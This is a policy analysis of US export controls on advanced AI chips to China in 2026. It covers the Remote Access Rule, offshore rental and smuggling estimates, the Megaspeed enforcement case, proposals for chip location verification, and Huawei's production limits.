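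WilmerHale finds the legal basis for the 90-day requirement unclear. BIS controls exports and transfers, and it treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer. But an operator that rented to a Chinese company before November and continues to do so has neither exported anything nor changed the use. The rule does not identify the prohibition that such an operator would break by continuing without a licence. It also does not define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS appears to mean the 12 million TPP threshold.

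### BIS's claim that renting was already unlawful

BIS maintains that many of these rentals were never allowed. Its October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the preamble to the new rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS interprets this phrase to include exports on a Chinese company's behalf, such as those to a data center where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

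The older control, on this interpretation, has no minimum size, so staying under 12 million TPP does not make an operator safe:

| Data center | Rented to a Chinese company | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s | 500 (63 percent, 7.9 million TPP) | Covered | Not covered |
| 4,000 H100s | 1,000 (25 percent, 15.8 million TPP) | Not covered | Covered |
| 2,000 H100s | 700 (35 percent, 11.1 million TPP) | Not covered | Not covered |

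Lawyers have been sceptical. The National Law Review article ridicules the idea that a prohibition had existed for three years without anyone noticing. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill's passage in the House partly to a perceived gap in BIS's authority. The bill has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

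BIS's support for the bill does not settle whether it already has this power, because an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has. Its interpretation is most plausible when an operator orders chips to fill a building that a Chinese company has already leased, because the operator is buying the chips for that company. It is much weaker when the company becomes a tenant after the chips arrive. Until a court rules, operators have to decide whether to report contracts that they had reason to think were lawful.

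### Five countries and a narrower tier

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even when there are no Chinese tenants, so a Malaysian university ordering a single server with advanced AI chips needs a licence. BIS says these countries present an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users. According to a National Law Review article (2026), BIS will decide case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

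All five countries were in tier two in 2025, and in some ways their position is now worse than the AI Diffusion Rule would have made it. The new rule gives their buyers neither a small-order exception nor a presumption of approval. But it sets no quota, so a government that satisfies Washington could receive far more than 50,000 H100s. Most former tier-two countries, including India and Poland, are not subject to the requirement.

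| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | Remote Access Rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where ordinary buyers need a licence | Everywhere, with exemptions for buyers from 18 allies and for small orders | Countries already under licensing, plus the five |
| National quota | About 50,000 H100s for 2025–2027 in each tier-two country | None |
| American companies building abroad | Limited to shares of their own total computing power | No licence in the five countries, with monthly reports |
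| Renting to Chinese companies | Limits attached to exemptions and authorisations | Licence above 12 million TPP at any data center abroad |
| Weights of leading closed models | Licence required | This control removed |

The exemption for American recipients also treats companies within the same country differently. Amazon could ship any number of chips to a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, if its supplier sent BIS a monthly report of the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A Malaysian, Japanese or German company would need a licence to install the same chips next door. Even companies from close allies are worse off than under the 2025 rule, when they could have applied for universal status. The distinction may exist because BIS can punish an American parent company directly, but it also gives American cloud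 companies an advantage over every competitor in the region. The exemption doesn't cover the data-center control, so Amazon would still need permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance.

The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Legal 500 reports that BIS is pursuing penalties for countries and companies that evade the rule, including import restrictions, a lower status in the export-control system and the Entity List. A government outside the five therefore has a reason to police its own data centers, although its companies can still buy freely. The new rule puts pressure on countries through the threat of being listed, rather than through quotas set in advance as the 2025 tiers did.

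In July 2026 BIS upgraded the United Arab Emirates' general status, citing the country's military partnership with the United States, and approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule requires a licence for other transactions there. Approval therefore applies to particular organisations, as it does for the American companies in Malaysia, and the Emirates had to negotiate for it.

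The rule also limits a third way around the controls, in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and a foreign factory makes it. BIS already presumes that certain advanced chips are data-center chips, and therefore controlled, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to show that a chip is not a data-center chip when its designer is from China, another restricted country or one of the five named countries. Factories also need a licence, wherever the chips are going, if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as authorised and so must already have approval.

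### The formal end of the 2025 rule

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS's promise not to enforce the 2025 tiers was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) judged that the finding would have little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but that it added to exporters' confusion.

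The Remote Access Rule deletes the tiers, the control on model weights, the small-order exception and the vetting programme for data centers. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without it, the new licence requirements would miss most of the hardware they are meant to cover.

### First effects in Southeast Asia

Share prices fell before BIS could have refused anyone a licence. On 17 November, the day after the announcement, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data-center infrastructure, each lost nearly 20 percent of their market value, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026). YTL Power, which works with Nvidia in Malaysia, fell almost 10 percent. The rule may not explain the whole fall, because investors in the region were already expecting closer scrutiny after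 allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The investment bank Natixis estimated how much business is at risk, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). It linked 32 percent of the combined operating data-center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China through known owners and tenants. Tenants are often secret, and if every unknown one were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. In the main estimate, Malaysia and Thailand each exceeded 45 percent, while Singapore was around 15 percent. These figures cover all data centers, including those without advanced AI chips, so they overstate what the rule directly affects.

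The companies most exposed are the "neoclouds", which borrow money to buy GPUs and rent them out. Natixis cites a cost model in which a mostly debt-funded cluster of B200s must be rented 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. A fully rented operator that lost a Chinese tenant using a third of its chips would fall to 67 percent and lose money unless it quickly found a replacement. The rating agency Fitch expects some neoclouds to offer their capacity to other customers at a discount, according to The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom*.

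Lenders have already pulled back. Natixis mentions a frozen $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware. Several bankers reviewing deals that depend on Chinese customers told Bloomberg that they had withdrawn from the deals or put them on hold (The Business Times, *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'*). One lender was seeking legal advice on whether the change in law could force early repayment of a $255 million loan to PaleBlueDot AI, an American neocloud, for chips that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu will use in Japan. Japan is not one of the five countries, but the 12 million TPP threshold applies there too.

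Some of this caution began in the months before the rule, when lenders started asking for large termination fees and higher upfront payments on loans for chips meant for Chinese customers. GMI Cloud wants to borrow $300 million for a data center in Thailand that would serve Tencent. Under a proposed term, it would have to repay the entire loan early if Washington put Tencent on a restricted list.

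These early reports describe paused loans and falling share prices more than cancelled leases. Existing tenants have until February, and Fitch thinks the long contracts that building owners often have for space, power and cooling will protect them at first. Demand from other customers also remains strong in places. Digital Realty, an American data-center company, was still choosing among tenants for 50 megawatts in Singapore and might now favor those that can import GPUs more easily, its regional head said in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Keppel, a Singaporean operator, expected no significant impact.

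Malaysia may find it harder to replace its Chinese tenants. By June, its data centers had signed power-supply agreements for 8.4 gigawatts, but only about 30 percent of that was linked to American companies, which can import chips without a licence. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told The Straits Times (*"Sudden chill amid a boom"*, 2026) that investors, who had been rushing to secure sites, had become more selective but had not left.

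## Smuggling, offshore rental and enforcement

The Remote Access Rule targets offshore rental, one of two large gaps in the controls. The other is smuggling, which has probably brought hundreds of thousands of American chips into China. Some observers conclude that the controls are for show. The business site Quartz wrote that a thriving black market had made the policy debate "largely academic". Whether these critics are right depends on how much computing power gets through and whether better enforcement would stop it.

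### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found. The best-known early attempt came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS drew on investigations by six news outlets and on 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that this data was probably unreliable. If the median is right, smuggled chips provided about a tenth of the computing power that China acquired that year for training models.

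Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had supplied China with about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's AI computing power.

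Epoch AI estimated this total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed allegations of diverted or missing chips totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of them. The larger involves about 141,000, and in it American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a company that passed it on to China. The other involves about 111,000 and concerns the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The case that Epoch AI ties to a guilty plea, involving the Texas company Hao Global, accounts for 1,776.

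Epoch AI then discounts the allegations, because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Using the midpoints of its assumptions leaves roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Finally, it adjusts for undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. Dividing 150,000 by 0.25 gives 600,000, close to the full simulation's median of 530,000. A detection rate of 10 percent would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would give fewer than 200,000. Almost all of the range therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for this rate in the main text, but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

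At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000. Averaging the two simulations produced the final figure and narrowed the interval, since errors in one partly cancel errors in the other. But both simulations depend heavily on investigative journalism, and Epoch AI thinks they probably include some of the same chips. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

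The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. CNAS counted chips, and a B200 does far more work than an H100. Epoch AI sets its own figures beside those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Year | Smuggled chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
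| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, Epoch AI's estimate is about 25% higher than CNAS's in number of chips and about 50% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the chips were older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were B200s or the newer B300s. The medians fall well within each other's intervals, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers from CNAS.

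### How much Chinese companies rent

None of these figures includes rented chips, and estimates of rental are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

The range is wide because its two ends measure different things. The upper figure is the amount available to rent. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left about 16 million. King then subtracted the capacity that leading American laboratories use, which left 11 million, and examined the smaller buyers more closely, which reduced the total to 9 million. Chinese companies could rent that much only if almost no other customer rented anything. The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists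 have reported, so it misses any that stayed secret.

King thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth if the reports are accurate, and cites a ChinaTalk simulation that arrived at about 1 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, or 5 percent of King's lower figure, so twenty secret contracts of that size would double that figure.

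Cloud companies know how much they rent to Chinese customers, but King found no sign that they publish the figure or share it with the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that comparing the computing power China's models need with the chips China is thought to own could reveal the rented share, but describes its own demand estimate as largely guesswork. The November 2026 rule may produce better information, because sellers must now collect evidence about a data center's customers.

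Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own factories. The median estimate for smuggling and King's lower estimate for offshore rental total 1.3 million. Some of the reported rentals may not have been running by then, but smuggling and rental appear to have supplied about as much computing power as legal imports and domestic production.

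### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Many of the missing 50,000 allegedly went to China, but the inventory gap does not show where they are. Epoch AI's simulation allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having reached China.

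The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises. Commerce opened the case in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in the statement (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*).

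Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which binds every seller, 17 months later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's decision, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. The joint statement did not address this.

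The delay was part of a wider pause in additions to the Entity List. BIS added 142 organisations in the 2025 fiscal year, then none between October 2025 and late November 2026. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that such a pause weakens the list, because smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the Megaspeed delay, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

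On 23 November BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, a standard that does not require proof that any had done so. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

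McGuire pointed out that the listing lacks the footnote BIS has used to extend such bans to foreign-made goods, and nearly all Nvidia's AI chips come from Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports BIS's reply that it is now unlawful to send Megaspeed advanced AI chips made anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports BIS on the most powerful chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. The Remote Access Rule had also imposed a licence requirement on Singapore and Malaysia four days before the listing. For the most powerful chips, the listing mainly replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial, which would have mattered far more in June 2025.

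On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and been reinstated by its board on the 23rd. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed, but acknowledged that some inspections had been blocked (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The next day Nvidia said in a filing that it needed more time to reassess whether shipments bound for Taiwan had complied with US rules (Newsbomb, *Nvidia*, 2026).

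### What BIS can police

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double BIS's annual spending on export control enforcement at the time. BIS's whole budget was $191 million when CNAS published that estimate and $235 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The request for 2027 is $450 million, though Congress sets the final amount. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026), the administration wants to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement positions.

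BIS has about 25 export control officers abroad, and the 2027 request would raise that number above 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries. Officers abroad carried out 88 percent of them, or about 65 each. The checks covered every kind of controlled product.

Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the increase is weak evidence about chip smuggling. A case against Cadence Design Systems for selling chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese organisations accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for the 2025 fiscal year. The largest settlement Kessler cited in 2026, $252 million from Applied Materials, concerned chipmaking machines.

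Criminal cases are a better measure. Under the current Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. One of these, Operation Gatekeeper, led to Hao Global's guilty plea over H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the operation, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China. Licensed sales are legally different from smuggling, but the timing could reasonably have confused a company deciding how seriously to take the rules.

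### Checking where a chip is

BIS usually cannot tell where a chip is once it leaves the first buyer. CNAS proposed that chip designers add software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China, and that BIS require regular proof as a condition of importing the chips.

One method, which BIS had already suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule, is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The check can confirm that a chip is near Singapore without tracking its exact position.

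The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require such a mechanism on exported AI chips and let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, statements from companies and location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Huang told senators that Nvidia had introduced a technology called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling. He was not describing the system in the bill, but his statement makes it harder to argue that monitoring is impossible.

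The bill leaves much to the Commerce Department's discretion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department a year to impose the requirement and provides for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. If the department chose only periodic inspections, the law could add little to existing checks.

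Opponents worry more about losing customers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts, and he expects AI customers to react the same way to tracking and other new restrictions. The comparison is imperfect because buyers of AI chips have fewer good alternatives today than satellite buyers did.

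On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill is not yet law, and even if it passes, checking a chip's location will not reveal who is renting it.

### Futile rules or weak enforcement

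Several facts support the view that smuggling makes the controls futile. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so the United States has to stop them before they arrive. Demand for smuggled chips also rises when the rules tighten. After the Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips into China in about three months, according to the *Financial Times*. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025 and attributes part of the increase to the tighter rules. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, which could again strengthen the incentive to smuggle.

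Prices suggest that the controls still restrict supply to some extent. Epoch AI reports that smuggled equipment can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and one order that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. Buyers would not pay so much if they could easily get the chips another way. At double the price, a Chinese laboratory with a fixed budget gets half as many chips, and it may go without the manufacturer's support. But scarcity has varied. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

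The concentration of known cases also suggests that enforcement could do more. If two companies handled most of the alleged diversion, stopping them earlier would have prevented much of it. The known cases are biased toward large schemes, which are easier to detect, and the dozens of dealers in China suggest that many smaller suppliers would remain. But investigators already knew of Megaspeed in 2024, and the long delay in listing it reflects decisions in Washington more than the difficulty of finding smugglers.

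Offshore rental does not fit either explanation well. For most of the period BIS had no clear ban to enforce, because its earlier guidance did not treat rental as an export. Washington can narrow this gap in the rules more effectively than it can address chips already smuggled, because an operator in Malaysia can end a tenant's access, while a chip that reaches China stays there for its working life.

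A fall in smuggling after enforcement improved would be the strongest evidence that enforcement had been weak. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling, but its estimates end in December 2025, eleven months before BIS listed Megaspeed.

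## How much computing power the controls deny China

Chinese companies get AI computing power through legal chip imports, smuggling, offshore rental, and purchases from Chinese chip designers, above all Huawei. Adding up these four sources shows roughly how much computing power China has. It is harder to estimate how much the controls deny China, because that depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls and what Beijing would have let them buy.

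### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk counted all four sources in April 2026, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median | 90 percent interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million | Reported clusters, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company shipment figures |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales reported by Nvidia and AMD |
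| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulations based on known cases |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of the total comes from Nvidia's weakened H20. About 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running trained models, so the conversion understates its value for that work.

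Shipment figures for Chinese chips are fairly good too, but it is less clear how well the chips perform. Huawei accounts for about 78 percent of this entry. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, based on the chip's peak speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire's CFR analysis, *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using the 60 percent figure would reduce the entry by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

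The smuggling and rental figures are much less certain. Using Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise the total by about 200,000. ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is only mildly reassuring, since the analyst who made the second estimate warned that both could be wrong by similar amounts.

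China's stock has grown since April. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report. IFP attributes nearly a quarter of the supply to rental and another fifth to smuggling (Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*). That would be about 1 million H100-equivalents rented and 900,000 smuggled.

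The smuggled share could be higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A megawatt powers about 760 to 1,500 H100-equivalents, depending on how new the chips are, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by April, and China had about 14 percent of them. American companies controlled nearly all the rest, so they had at most about six times as much computing power as China. IFP estimates a much larger American lead, about 16 to 1, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses the same ratio.

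The 16-to-1 ratio is hard to reconcile with IFP's own total of 4.6 million for China, since 16 times that is about 74 million. Epoch AI's figures come to 20 million sold through 2025 and 23 million from Nvidia in 2026, so Google, Amazon and others would have to supply about 30 million in 2026 alone. The ratio probably leaves out some of China's sources, such as rented chips. A ratio below 10 to 1 fits the totals better.

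### How much more China might have bought

According to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China had kept a 20 percent share of Nvidia's output, its companies would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone, the same number IFP thinks they have accumulated from all sources. A 10 percent share would still give them 2.3 million.

These figures probably overstate how much computing power the controls deny China. The old revenue share included gaming chips, and Nvidia cannot make enough AI chips to satisfy its American customers, so even without the controls it might have sold China less than that share implies. Chinese companies have also made up part of the loss by smuggling or renting about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. In 2026, when Washington offered to sell China better chips, Beijing kept most of them out.

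### Why Huawei cannot make up the difference

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips would together have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, under 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure would be only 6 percent. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

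Huawei's chips are slow partly because SMIC has to make them with older circuit-printing machines, which fit fewer transistors into the same area. The newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million using the process planned for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

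A less mature process also spoils more chips. Manufacturers cut each silicon wafer into dies, the pieces that become processors, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the share of working dies, or yield, is approximately

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. That implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At the same rate, only 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's, about 665 square millimetres, would work, but 35 percent of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would. Since more of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, SMIC would get more than three times as many good ones from each.

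SMIC's manufacturing difficulties probably explain why Huawei gave its 2026 chip, the 950, less silicon than its 2025 chip, the 910C. In December 2025, McGuire noticed that the 950 would be less powerful than the 910C and suspected that SMIC was struggling. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because TSMC made many of them. By McGuire's account, TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. In September 2026, CNAS estimated SMIC's yield on its 7-nanometre process at 26 percent, against 90 percent at TSMC, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

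Even so, SMIC could probably make enough dies. An older SemiAnalysis forecast put Huawei's needs at no more than 20,000 wafers a month, a third of the 60,000 it expected SMIC to be able to process on its advanced lines in 2026. The tighter limit is HBM. Since the December 2024 controls, Huawei has relied on four other sources of memory, and by Epoch AI's estimate only one of them is Chinese HBM:

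| Chips made in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Mostly HBM stockpiled before the controls |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips therefore use no HBM. The 950PR moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. It can process a user's prompt efficiently, because that stage depends mostly on arithmetic, but it is worse at generating the answer, because that stage requires repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory.

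Chinese companies built the stockpile in late 2024 by rushing to buy about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT has begun producing HBM3, which Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, the Hindustan Times reports.

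If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Epoch AI breaks this gap into two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of roughly 200 times. In 2028 it has 11 times as much usable HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of roughly 100 times. Chinese factories will have eased the memory shortage by then, but Nvidia's chips will have improved much faster than Huawei's.

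Smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in over $40 billion worth of HBM in 2028, ten times what Chinese factories supplied to it that year, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case that Epoch AI considers for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

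Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of processor circuits on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first in phone chips and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031 it hopes to pack transistors as densely as a 1.4-nanometre process would. Stacking is harder in large AI chips than in phone chips, which are small and run cool, because a large AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat and both dies in a stack have to work. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made on a much finer process than Huawei's.

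Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and later versions will link thousands. These systems do well on some measures, but they use up scarce chips. One CloudMatrix costs about $8 million, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

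Other forecasts show a gap of similar size. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which was a very aggressive assumption at the time. Huawei's output would then be 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates McGuire had found, so McGuire's more cautious case was too low. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's hardly changed, though, because Nvidia grew as well.

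The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China if no American chips reached China. In congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited IFP figures that put Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of the American total.

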